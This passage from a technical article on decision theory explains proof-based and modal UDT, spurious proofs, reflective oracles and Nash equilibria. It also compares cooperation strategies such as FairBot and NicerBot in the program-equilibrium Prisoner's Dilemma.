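3. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so ⊢ □φ → φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ φ.

So PA proves φ, and the agent takes the $5. PA hasn't proved anything false. The agent avoids the $10 because of a proof that taking it leads to $0, and that theorem is true only because the agent avoids the $10. Theorists call such proofs *spurious*. PA also proves that taking the $10 leads to $10, but the agent stops searching before it finds that proof.

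Checking the amounts in a different order would fix the problem here, but it is unsatisfying for an agent's choices to depend on such details. An earlier version of proof-based UDT searched for proofs up to a fixed length, and Slepnev objected that the limit was an arbitrary constant unrelated to the world program. No one could define exactly what distinguishes a spurious conditional from a serious one, either.

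### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev's agent avoids spurious proofs by adding a step at the beginning:

1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A = a → U = u. If there is no such u for some action, stop without an answer.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proved that the agent doesn't take a certain action, the agent would take that action, or another one that PA had also proved it doesn't take. Either way, PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it has no proof that the agent avoids any particular action, and the agent never acts on this step.

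Each action therefore has at most one provable utility. If PA proved both that taking the $10 leads to $10 and that it leads to $0, PA would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The correct statements follow from the world's code alone, so the agent finds them and takes the $10. In Newcomb's problem, the agent likewise proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000, so it takes one box.

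The repair depends on the halting oracle because the agent has to know that no proof of any length exists before it can get past step 1. Without an oracle, the agent would have to stop searching at some limit. PA can prove the result of any computation that halts, so it would then prove what the agent does, and therefore also prove spurious conditionals about the other actions. Whether these did any harm would depend on how long their proofs were.

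With the oracle, the agent's action depends on certain proofs not existing. PA can't prove that a statement has no proof in PA. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA would also be proving its own consistency, which it can't do. The agent is still deterministic, but PA can't prove which action it will take.

### Searching from the best outcome down

There is a neater version without an explicit first step. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, write it as a search through the possible outcomes from best to worst:

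- For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order.
- As soon as PA proves that an action leads to that outcome, take the action.
- If the search finds no such proof for any outcome, take the first action in the order.

If PA proved that this agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, which would make PA unsound, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome or there are no spurious proofs. The agent that took the $5 went wrong by searching from the worst outcome up.

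The agent is updateless because it applies the same search to policies. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) give a blackmail example in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A researcher who has an agent's source code can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases it only after predicting that the agent will pay. The agent's search starts with its best outcome, losing nothing. PA proves that a policy of refusing leads to this outcome, because a researcher who predicts refusal never releases the virus. The agent therefore adopts that policy, whereas an agent that chose only after the virus was released would prefer to pay.

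These safeguards only protect the agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider using the search to find the best action for another program, which always outputs Low. High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program doesn't output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3. If the search checks Med before High, it wrongly picks Med. So proof-based UDT doesn't provide a general theory of counterpossibles.

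### How well modal UDT does

In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), restated the model in provability logic, the logic of the symbol □. This version is called *modal UDT*, and Benja Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and others developed it further. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation. The formula for the agent's action mentions the world only inside □, because the agent can prove things about the world but can't run it. The formula for the world can mention the agent's action directly. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that the two formulas together have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. An ordinary program can compute that solution, as it can for matches between modal agents.

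The main results concern decision problems that are provably *fair*, or "extensional", meaning PA proves that the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with any rival agent whose choice also depends only on what is provable about the world. On any provably fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if modal UDT searches for proofs in a sound system strong enough to prove the rival's action and outcome.

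Suppose the system proves that the rival takes action a and gets outcome o. Since the problem is provably fair, the system also proves that modal UDT would get o by taking a. Modal UDT searches from the best outcome down, so it either reaches this proof or stops earlier at an outcome at least as good. Because the system is sound, modal UDT gets the outcome it has proved.

PA alone may not be strong enough, but for any given problem and rival, it is enough to add some axiom from a sequence of increasingly strong ones. The first is that PA is consistent, the second is that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and so on.

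However, no version is optimal on every fair problem. For any version, we can write a world that computes what that version would do, then gives the second-best outcome for that action and the best outcome for any other. The problem is fair because the outcome depends only on the action, but that version gets the second-best outcome. A version with stronger axioms can work out what the first one does and choose differently, but it will fail on some other fair problem.

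### Copies and near-copies

A Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy is a fair problem, because the world runs the same program twice. PA proves from the code that if A is "cooperate", both players cooperate and the agent gets 1, and that if A is "defect", it gets 0. Modal UDT starts with the best payoff, 2. It finds no proof that either action leads to 2, since the agent can't get 2 against a copy and any such proof would be spurious. It moves on to 1, finds the proof for cooperating, and cooperates. The agent proves that both players will act alike, which Hofstadter's superrational players have to assume.

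In 2011, Slepnev had no good solution for agents that weren't identical. One commenter on Slepnev's model thought different algorithms would be moderately difficult to handle and unequal payoffs very difficult.

Löb's theorem does settle some of these cases. Suppose two separately written programs both follow Slepnev's three steps, and both check "cooperate" before "defect" in step 1. Let M be the sentence "the two agents make the same move".

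1. Suppose PA proves M. Then if PA proves that one agent avoids a move, it proves that the other avoids it too. So if either agent acts in step 1, both do, and they make the same move.
2. If neither acts in step 1, each can use M to prove that cooperating leads to 1 and defecting leads to 0. So both cooperate.
3. The moves match in both cases, so ⊢ □M → M. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ M.

Since PA is sound, neither agent acts in step 1, so both cooperate. The payoffs don't have to be equal. If player 2's payoffs were all ten times larger, the proof would be the same, because each player would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

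This kind of cooperation is fragile. It fails if, in step 1, agent 1 checks "cooperate" first but agent 2 checks "defect" first. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and each agent would take the first action it checked. Agent 1 would cooperate, agent 2 would defect, and agent 1 would get −1. If PA proved that cooperating gives agent 1 a payoff of 1, it would rule out this outcome and so prove its own consistency. PA can't do that, so agent 1 never cooperates. Both agents stop without an answer, even though PA is consistent and neither ever acts on step 1.

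The argument also fails if the players disagree about which matching outcome is better. Suppose two friends want to go to the same place, but one prefers the theatre and the other the cinema. If PA proved that they would make the same choice, each would choose their own favourite and their choices would differ. So PA doesn't prove this, and both agents again stop without an answer.

### Opponents that respond to proofs

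Slepnev's agent doesn't cooperate even with FairBot. To keep the example simple, suppose that it defects whenever it would otherwise stop without an answer.

To choose cooperation, the agent would need a proof that defecting leads to 0, that is, that if it defects, FairBot defects too. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that the agent cooperates. So the agent needs PA to prove "if PA proves that I cooperate, then I cooperate". By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves that the agent cooperates. But then PA would prove that the agent doesn't defect, and step 1 would make it defect. So the agent never finds the proof it needs, and it defects. FairBot defects too and each gets 0, whereas CooperateBot, which doesn't reason at all, gets 1 against FairBot.

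The optimality result doesn't apply here, because FairBot responds to what is provable about the agent rather than directly to what the agent does. No similar result could cover all such problems. Suppose one world gives a good outcome only if PA proves that the agent takes action a, and another only if PA proves that it takes action b. An agent that always takes a succeeds in the first, and one that always takes b succeeds in the second, but no agent whose choice depends only on what is provable about its world succeeds in both. If one did, PA would prove that it acts differently in the two worlds. But PA also proves that if PA is inconsistent, the agent acts the same way in both, because every search for a proof succeeds. PA would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible.

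In other games, the agent can predict its opponent perfectly and still do badly. Soares and Fallenstein describe Slepnev's game, in which a human and a UDT agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the sum is at most 10, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human, who can't simulate the agent but knows that it is a good predictor. The human therefore writes 9, and the agent, predicting this, writes 1 because that is its best reply.

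### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher raised a similar problem, now known as *agent simulates predictor*. In this variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, while the predictor can only use more abstract reasoning about the agent. The agent can work out what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes seems better whatever it finds. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty.

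*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes the problem precise. The predictor searches for proofs up to some large length N in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. It fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent is the version of UDT that searches from the best outcome down, and it considers PA proofs of any length.

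- The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it and prove what the prediction is.
- If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. This is the best outcome, so the agent takes both.
- If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,000, and it doesn't prove that either action leads to anything better. The agent again takes both.
- ZFC has a short proof of all this, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

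The agent gets $1,000. A simple program that always takes one box would get $1,000,000.

The Prisoner's Dilemma works the same way if the opponent cooperates only when it finds a ZFC proof, within the length limit, that the agent will cooperate. PA can prove the opponent's move by tracing its search, so the agent defects whichever move that is. The opponent proves that the agent will defect, and defects too. Each gets 0, although CooperateBot would get 1 against the same opponent.

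The agent succeeds if it swaps proof systems with the predictor, so that the predictor uses PA with no length limit and the agent uses ZFC with a limit of N. The agent's search is now finite, so PA can trace it and prove which action the agent takes. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, so it has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can then prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box and gets the money. For the same reason, this agent cooperates with FairBot. It succeeds because it can prove that the prediction will match its choice, but can't work out the prediction independently of that choice.

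One reply to the problem is that taking both boxes is correct when the agent relies on PA. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable. A commenter on the formal version considers this reply but still finds the result worrying. PA proves that taking one box leads to $0 and doesn't prove that it leads to $1,000,000, although the predictor is accurate and would have filled the box for an agent that provably took only one.

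The predictor differs from a rock with "two boxes" written on it because it reasoned about this agent's code, and would have made a different prediction about different code. Another reply treats the two as equivalent, since the agent can read off the prediction without considering its own choice. But from the updateless point of view, the prediction's dependence on the code is a reason to be the kind of agent that takes one box.

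One can also reject the problem as unfair, because two programs that both take one box could receive different amounts if ZFC had a short proof of what one does but not of what the other does. The problem therefore falls outside the class that the optimality result covers. But so do matches against FairBot and other opponents that reason about the agent, which are the cases that matter most for cooperation.

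Some theorists would instead change the agent so that it chooses its policy before working out the prediction, or ignores the prediction after working it out. Slepnev wanted a theory that would do this automatically when it helped, but his formal agent acts on every proof it finds. An agent that works with probabilities might choose its policy early, when it has some confidence in the predictor but can't yet simulate it. A proof-based agent can't do the same by starting with short proofs, because confidence in a stronger proof system doesn't build up gradually within a weaker one. If both players choose early, each may try to commit first.

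## Best-responding agents with a reflective oracle

Proof-based agents avoid contradiction because some of their opponents' moves are unprovable. A reflective oracle answers questions about every program, including programs that use the same oracle, but its answers concern probabilities. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) used one in *Reflective Oracles* to build agents that predict each other accurately and then take the action with the highest expected utility. These agents behave as standard game theory predicts, which includes defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

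### What the oracle answers

The programs in this setting can toss coins and consult the oracle, and each outputs 0 or 1 if it stops. A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. Roughly, the question is whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. An oracle O is *reflective* if the following holds for every M and p, when M itself runs with O:

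- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, O answers 0.
- Otherwise, O may give either answer or choose between them at random, with any probabilities.

If M always stops, the second condition means that M outputs 1 with probability below p. The definition then leaves the oracle's answer open only when that probability is exactly p. It leaves more open if M might run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but the definition permits any answer for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5.

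A version of the program Contrary shows how the oracle avoids contradiction by randomizing. The program queries the oracle about whether Contrary outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then Contrary outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x is below 1/2, Contrary outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, which would make x equal to 1.
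- If x is above 1/2, Contrary outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, which would make x equal to 0.
- If x is exactly 1/2, Contrary outputs 1 exactly half the time. This equals the threshold, so the oracle may randomize, and everything is consistent.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this question by tossing a fair coin. It gives definite answers at other thresholds, such as 1 at 0.4 and 0 at 0.6. So a program can estimate Contrary's probability of outputting 1, which is 0.5, to any accuracy by asking about a series of thresholds. But it can't predict Contrary's output on a particular run, because Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the oracle randomizes separately each time, even when two programs ask the same question.

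### Why reflective oracles exist

Contrary involves only one question, but a reflective oracle has to answer infinitely many, about programs that may all query it about each other. Its answers must also be consistent with what the programs then do. Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

The theorem concerns a set K of points and a rule f that assigns to each point x a set of points in K, written f(x). It guarantees that some point x belongs to its own set f(x), provided that:

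- K is *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and *compact*, which in finite dimensions means that it is bounded and includes its own edges.
- Each set f(x) is convex and contains at least one point.
- f has a *closed graph*. If a sequence of points x₁, x₂, … approaches x, and points y₁, y₂, … chosen from their respective sets approach y, then y belongs to f(x).

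For Contrary, K is the interval from 0 to 1, and f(x) contains the probabilities with which the oracle may answer 1, given how Contrary behaves when that probability is x. So f(x) contains only 1 when x is below 1/2, only 0 when x is above 1/2, and every number from 0 to 1 when x is exactly 1/2. The graph of f is a line along the top that drops vertically at 1/2 and continues along the bottom. It has to cross the diagonal, where the output equals the input, and it does so at 1/2. If the oracle couldn't randomize, f(1/2) would contain only 0 and 1, so it would not be convex, and the graph would jump over the diagonal.

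In the full proof, each point of K is an infinite table. For every question, the table lists a probability that the oracle answers 1, and for every program, a candidate probability that the program outputs 1. Given an old table, f permits any new table that meets two requirements:

- Its oracle answers obey the rules for a reflective oracle, judged by the old table's probabilities for the programs.
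- Its probability for each program follows from the old table by one step of computation. For example, if a program starts by tossing a fair coin, its new probability is the average of the old probabilities for the two ways it might continue. If it starts by consulting the oracle, the average is weighted by the oracle's probabilities in the old table.

Every entry lies between 0 and 1, so the tables form a compact convex set. At least one new table is always permitted, and so is any mixture of two permitted tables. The graph is closed because if a program's probability is above p in the limit of a sequence of tables, it is above p in every table from some point on. So by the theorem, some table is consistent with itself, and its oracle answers define a reflective oracle.

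There is more than one reflective oracle. For example, a program called Agreeable asks the same question about itself as Contrary, but outputs the answer instead of its opposite. If the oracle always answers 1, Agreeable always outputs 1 and the answer is correct. The oracle can also always answer 0, or toss a fair coin. Each of these three behaviors is consistent, and a reflective oracle exists for each.

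A reflective oracle can also answer arbitrarily about programs that never stop. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that these answers can encode any probability distribution over sequences of outputs, including ones that no ordinary program could compute. There are therefore a great many reflective oracles, and a program's behaviour can depend on which one it uses.

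### An agent that asks one question

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1. A world program W(a) returns what happens if it takes action a, and a utility function u gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The agent can't safely run W for both actions, because W may contain other agents that are trying to do the same thing. Fallenstein and colleagues instead define another program, E:

1. Run W(1) and W(0) and find the utility of each outcome.
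2. Output 1 with probability (u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2, and otherwise output 0.

Across all the randomness in the world, E outputs 1 more than half the time exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes the action whose number the oracle returns.

For example, suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

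The agent never runs E. It finishes after asking the oracle a single question, so other agents' world programs can safely include the agent. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may return either, and both are optimal. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, compare the better one with the third, and so on. If the agent is uncertain about the world, W can begin by sampling a hypothesis from the agent's beliefs.

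This agent is a causal decision theorist, because W(a) replaces only the agent's own output. The designer specifies in W(a) what would follow from each action, so spurious proofs can't mislead the agent about the consequences. They could mislead Slepnev's agent because it had to discover the consequences of its actions by proof.

### Why these agents play a Nash equilibrium

Suppose the world contains several agents of this kind. When one of them evaluates an action, its world program substitutes that action for the agent's own output and calls the other agents' actual programs to find out what they do. The agent therefore compares its actions against the others' true probabilities, and it never takes an action if another action would do better. When every agent does this, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

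Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the converse. For every Nash equilibrium of a game between such agents, there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it. They regard the result as a foundation for classical game theory, which usually starts with a list of players and gives them a special status. Agents with a reflective oracle instead treat their opponents as ordinary parts of the world.

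Some games have equilibria only in mixed strategies, in which players randomize. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. Two deterministic players can't both predict each other. If player 1 chose heads, player 2 would foresee this and choose tails, but player 1 would foresee that and choose tails too.

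Let h₁ and h₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads, and let heads be action 1. Player 1 wins the dollar with probability h₂ if it chooses heads and 1 − h₂ if it chooses tails. Player 1's program E therefore outputs 1 with probability (h₂ − (1 − h₂) + 1)/2, which equals h₂. Player 2 wants the choices to differ, so its version of E outputs 1 with probability 1 − h₁.

So player 1 asks whether player 2 chooses heads more than half the time, and player 2 asks whether player 1 chooses tails more than half the time. If h₂ were above 1/2, player 1 would always choose heads, so player 2 would always choose tails and h₂ would be 0. If h₂ were below 1/2, player 1 would always choose tails, so player 2 would always choose heads and h₂ would be 1. Therefore h₂ must be 1/2, and h₁ must be 1/2 for the same reason.

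Each agent asks the oracle its question and does what the answer indicates, so all the randomness comes from the oracle. At equilibrium, each agent is indifferent between heads and tails, so its own payoff gives it no reason to choose them equally often. The oracle has to use even odds because otherwise the other agent's best reply would change.

If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play. For example, the two friends choosing between the theatre and the cinema might each get 2 for going together to their own favourite, 1 for going together to the other's, and 0 for going alone. With some reflective oracles both go to the theatre, and with others both go to the cinema. With still others, each chooses their own favourite two-thirds of the time. They then often miss each other, and each averages only 2/3, less than they would get by going together to either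 place. All of these oracles satisfy the definition, so it gives no reason to expect a good equilibrium. Choosing among reflective oracles is a separate problem, which cooperative oracles address.

### Defecting against an exact copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent defects whichever reflective oracle it uses. Action 1 is cooperating and action 0 is defecting. The payoffs run from −1 to 2, so adding 1 and dividing by 3 rescales them to the required range of 0 to 1. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, or 1/3 after rescaling. Its program E therefore outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. This is below the threshold of 1/2, so every reflective oracle returns 0.

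The calculation is the same if the opponent is an exact copy that uses the same oracle. Each copy can predict the other perfectly, but both still defect.

The agent defects because of how it imagines its alternatives. If A is the agent's program and F(a, b) is its rescaled payoff when it plays a and the other player plays b, then its actual payoff against a copy is F(A, A). The agent evaluates its options by replacing only the first A, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, so it compares F(1, A) with F(0, A). In both cases the copy does what A actually does, which is defect, so the agent imagines cooperating while a copy running the same program on the same question defects.

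An FDT agent would instead compare F(1, 1), which is 2/3, with F(0, 0), which is 1/3. The corresponding version of E outputs 1 with probability (2/3 − 1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3, so the same oracle answers 1 and both copies cooperate. The agent consults the oracle in the same way as before. Only the world program has changed, and it now treats both outputs as varying together.

This repair works only because the designer has marked the second player as a copy. If the second player's program were slightly different, the designer would have to decide how its output depends on the agent's, which is the problem that FDT leaves open. The oracle can't solve this problem because it reports only what programs actually do.

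Other agents with reflective oracles can cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes learning agents that use these oracles and predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. Such an agent reasons like an evidential decision theorist, so it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself. This is further evidence that the oracle doesn't cause the defection.

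### What an ordinary program can approximate

The proof from Kakutani's theorem doesn't give a way to find a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, showed that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. This means an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses for each of the oracle's probabilities that get arbitrarily close to the right value as the program runs. There is generally no way to tell how long it must run to get within a given distance of that value.

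The halting problem is limit-computable in this sense. An algorithm can run a program, guess "no, it never stops" while the program is still running, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but as long as it is "no", it might still change.

Leike and colleagues find their oracle by a search through approximate tables of answers:

1. Put all possible questions in a list.
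2. At stage k, keep a table with answers to the first k questions, where each answer is a probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
3. Run the programs in those questions for k steps each, using the table as the oracle, and reject the table if their outputs so far contradict it.
4. Look for a more precise table that covers k + 1 questions, stays close to the current one and passes the same test. If there is none, go back and try a different table.

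A reflective oracle exists, and its rounded answers would pass every test, so the search never runs out of tables. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search returns to any given stage only finitely often. The tables therefore converge, and their limit is a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues extended the method to programs with more than two possible outputs.

As a result, the equilibrium strategies of these agents are also limit-computable in any game whose rules an ordinary program can compute. By contrast, Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, is not limit-computable, although very nearly optimal versions of it are.

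The oracle is limit-computable, but no program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities to within 1/3 and signal when it has done so. Suppose one could. Then we could write a new version of Contrary that computes the oracle's answer about itself, without asking the oracle, and does the opposite. This program uses no randomness, so the oracle would have to answer correctly with certainty, and an estimate within 1/3 would be enough to reveal the answer. The program would then do the opposite and make that answer wrong. An agent that relied on the guesses available at some deadline might therefore choose the wrong action, with no way to tell that the guesses were still far from their limit.

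A similar argument shows that no program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If one could, it would work with the limit-computable oracle in particular. It could then compute any limit-computable quantity to a known accuracy, which leads to the same contradiction.

More limited versions of the oracle are computable. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to convert the questions asked by a finite group of programs into an ordinary game with finitely many players, provided that the programs ask only about each other and there is a limit on how many questions each can ask. Any equilibrium of that game gives a consistent set of answers, so a standard algorithm for finding equilibria can replace the oracle. The post *resource limited reflective oracles* describes another computable variant, which answers only questions about programs that run for a sufficiently short time.

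Even with enough computing power, the players would need to find the same oracle. If the two friends ran different searches, one might find an oracle that predicts both will go to the theatre, and the other an oracle that predicts both will go to the cinema. Each would then best-respond to a false prediction. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for people in the real world, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

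## Agents that match the other player's probability of cooperating

With a reflective oracle, a best-responder can find out exactly how likely the other player is to cooperate, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it defects regardless. FairBot, which uses proofs, does better because its cooperation depends on the other player's. An agent that uses predictions instead can do something similar by matching the other player's predicted probability of cooperating.

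### The exact matcher

An *exact matcher* cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. It picks a random number t between 0 and 1, asks the oracle whether the opponent cooperates with probability greater than t, and cooperates if the answer is yes. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, then t is less than q with probability q, so the matcher also cooperates with probability q. The program can generate t one binary digit at a time and stop once the oracle's answers show whether t is above or below q, which takes two questions on average.

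No opponent can exploit this agent. Both players cooperate with probability q, so each gets an expected payoff of 2q − q = q, which is 1 against CooperateBot and 0 against DefectBot.

*Cooperative Oracles* points out that when the agent plays a copy of itself, any probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 is a fixed point if both copies share it, so the oracle determines whether they cooperate. One remedy is to choose the oracle carefully, which is the purpose of cooperative oracles. Another is to change the agent so that only one fixed point remains.

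Exact matching also fails against a slightly less cooperative opponent. Suppose the exact matcher cooperates with probability p, and its opponent, Undercutter, cooperates with probability q = p − 0.01, or never cooperates if that would be negative. The exact matcher needs p = q, but q is less than p unless both are 0, so the only fixed point is mutual defection.

### NicerBot

Jessica Taylor, who helped to develop reflective oracles, proposed a variant named NicerBot. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise matches its opponent. So if the opponent cooperates with probability q, NicerBot cooperates with probability

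p = ε + (1 − ε)q.

It is easier to see what follows from this by looking at defection. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

1 − p = (1 − ε)(1 − q),

so NicerBot always defects a little less often than its opponent, unless the opponent never defects. If both players are NicerBots, each must defect 1 − ε times as often as the other. This is possible only if neither ever defects, so p = q = 1 is the only fixed point. Two NicerBots therefore cooperate with every reflective oracle. They needn't use the same ε, and one of them can even be an exact matcher.

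DefectBot never cooperates (q = 0), so NicerBot cooperates with it with probability ε and loses ε on average, while DefectBot gains 2ε. A best-responder also defects against NicerBot, because it treats NicerBot's behaviour as fixed. It gets only 2ε, when it could have had 1 by cooperating.

Against Undercutter, q = p − 0.01. With ε = 0.05, the equation becomes p = 0.05 + 0.95(p − 0.01), which gives p = 0.81 and q = 0.80. The table compares the two agents and lists each agent's probability of cooperating before its opponent's.

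| Opponent | Exact matcher | NicerBot, ε = 0.05 | Payoffs with NicerBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | any p, same p | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CooperateBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| DefectBot | 0, 0 | 0.05, 0 | −0.05, 0.10 |
| Undercutter | 0, 0 | 0.81, 0.80 | 0.79, 0.82 |

Undercutter does slightly better than NicerBot, but worse than the payoff of 1 it would get by cooperating fully. If Undercutter's probability of cooperating is δ lower than NicerBot's, then NicerBot defects with probability δ(1 − ε)/ε, which is 19δ when ε = 0.05.

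A smaller ε reduces the loss to DefectBot but makes cooperation more fragile. As δ rises towards ε, Undercutter's probability of cooperating falls to 0. A NicerBot with ε = 0.01 would lose only 0.01 to DefectBot, but Undercutter would always defect against it.

### Simulating the opponent instead of asking an oracle

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a version of NicerBot that needs no oracle. It is the *ε-grounded FairBot* discussed earlier, which avoids an infinite regress by cooperating outright with probability ε and otherwise copying its opponent's simulated move. The simulated move is a random sample of what the opponent does, so copying it means cooperating with probability q, and the equation for p is the same as NicerBot's.

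Without ε, two simulating programs would never stop, while two programs with an oracle would stop but might both defect. Simulation takes longer as ε shrinks, but the number of oracle queries NicerBot makes hardly changes. Much of the extra simulation is unnecessary, since two copies only pass "cooperate" back up a long chain of simulations. Oesterheld suggested on AXRP that a clever compiler could detect this and skip the chain.

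The design comes from *tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The ε-grounded FairBot follows the same process in simulation. Cooperating without looking corresponds to the first round, and copying the simulated move corresponds to every later one. Against a constant defector, tit for tat loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Over 1/ε rounds, it loses an average of ε per round, the same as NicerBot loses to DefectBot.

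Oesterheld generalized this to other two-player games. Any strategy for the repeated game that responds only to the opponent's last move can be turned into a program. With probability ε, the program makes the strategy's opening move. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and responds to the simulated move as the strategy would. The program inherits properties of the strategy, including how far an opponent can exploit it. The method doesn't cover strategies that need a longer memory, such as "grim trigger", which defects forever after a single defection.

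Simulating programs can also cooperate with proof-based ones. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers the ε-grounded FairBot playing against the original FairBot. Let E be the sentence "the ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate with FairBot".

1. If PA proves E, then FairBot cooperates, by its definition.
2. If FairBot cooperates, then the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too, whether or not it runs the simulation. So E is true.
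3. PA can follow this reasoning, so ⊢ □E → E, and by Löb's theorem ⊢ E.

Both therefore cooperate. PrudentBot, however, defects against the ε-grounded FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. PrudentBot cooperates if its designer relaxes the test so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε. This is evidence that these designs, unlike CliqueBot, can cooperate without their designers agreeing on a method beforehand.

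Like the original FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. Oesterheld told AXRP that this may be less of a flaw than it looks, because a sophisticated player might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third checks how its opponent treats the second, and so on. A program facing CooperateBot might then be inside a simulation run by the next program in the series, and would lose that program's cooperation by defecting. The argument depends on who wrote the opponent, and is weak in a tournament where many entrants have simply written bad programs.

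### Is NicerBot a best response to itself?

Scott Garrabrant's *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* (2017) states that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. This seems to contradict Oesterheld, who proves that two ε-grounded FairBots are in equilibrium.

Whether NicerBot is a best response to itself depends partly on what a player can change. Suppose player 2 is a NicerBot that is certain to cooperate, and player 1 can change only its own move. Player 1 gets 2q − p = 2 − p, so it does best by defecting. In this sense NicerBot is not a best response to itself, but neither is any other program that ever cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, including FairBot.

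In a program game, a player who deviates submits a different program, and NicerBot responds to it just as the simulating program did earlier. Each unit of defection gains the deviating player 1 but loses them 2(1 − ε), so two NicerBots are in equilibrium as long as ε is below one half. Oesterheld gives the limit as two thirds because he uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting and 0 for being the victim. In that game, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other player gains 3. In general, the other player's gain multiplied by 1 − ε must be at least as large as what the cooperating player gives up.

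Another possible explanation is that Garrabrant meant his description of NicerBot literally. He describes it as cooperating with probability ε greater than its opponent, which gives p = q + ε, up to a maximum of 1. Two such programs also cooperate fully. But a deviator can cooperate with probability 1 − ε and still receive full cooperation, for a payoff of 2 − (1 − ε) = 1 + ε. This version therefore isn't a best response to itself, even when the opponent responds to the deviation. The equilibrium depends on NicerBot *mixing* outright cooperation with matching, because every extra defection then makes NicerBot defect more too. Garrabrant gives only a one-line description, so it is unclear whether he meant the literal version or was thinking of changes to a single move.

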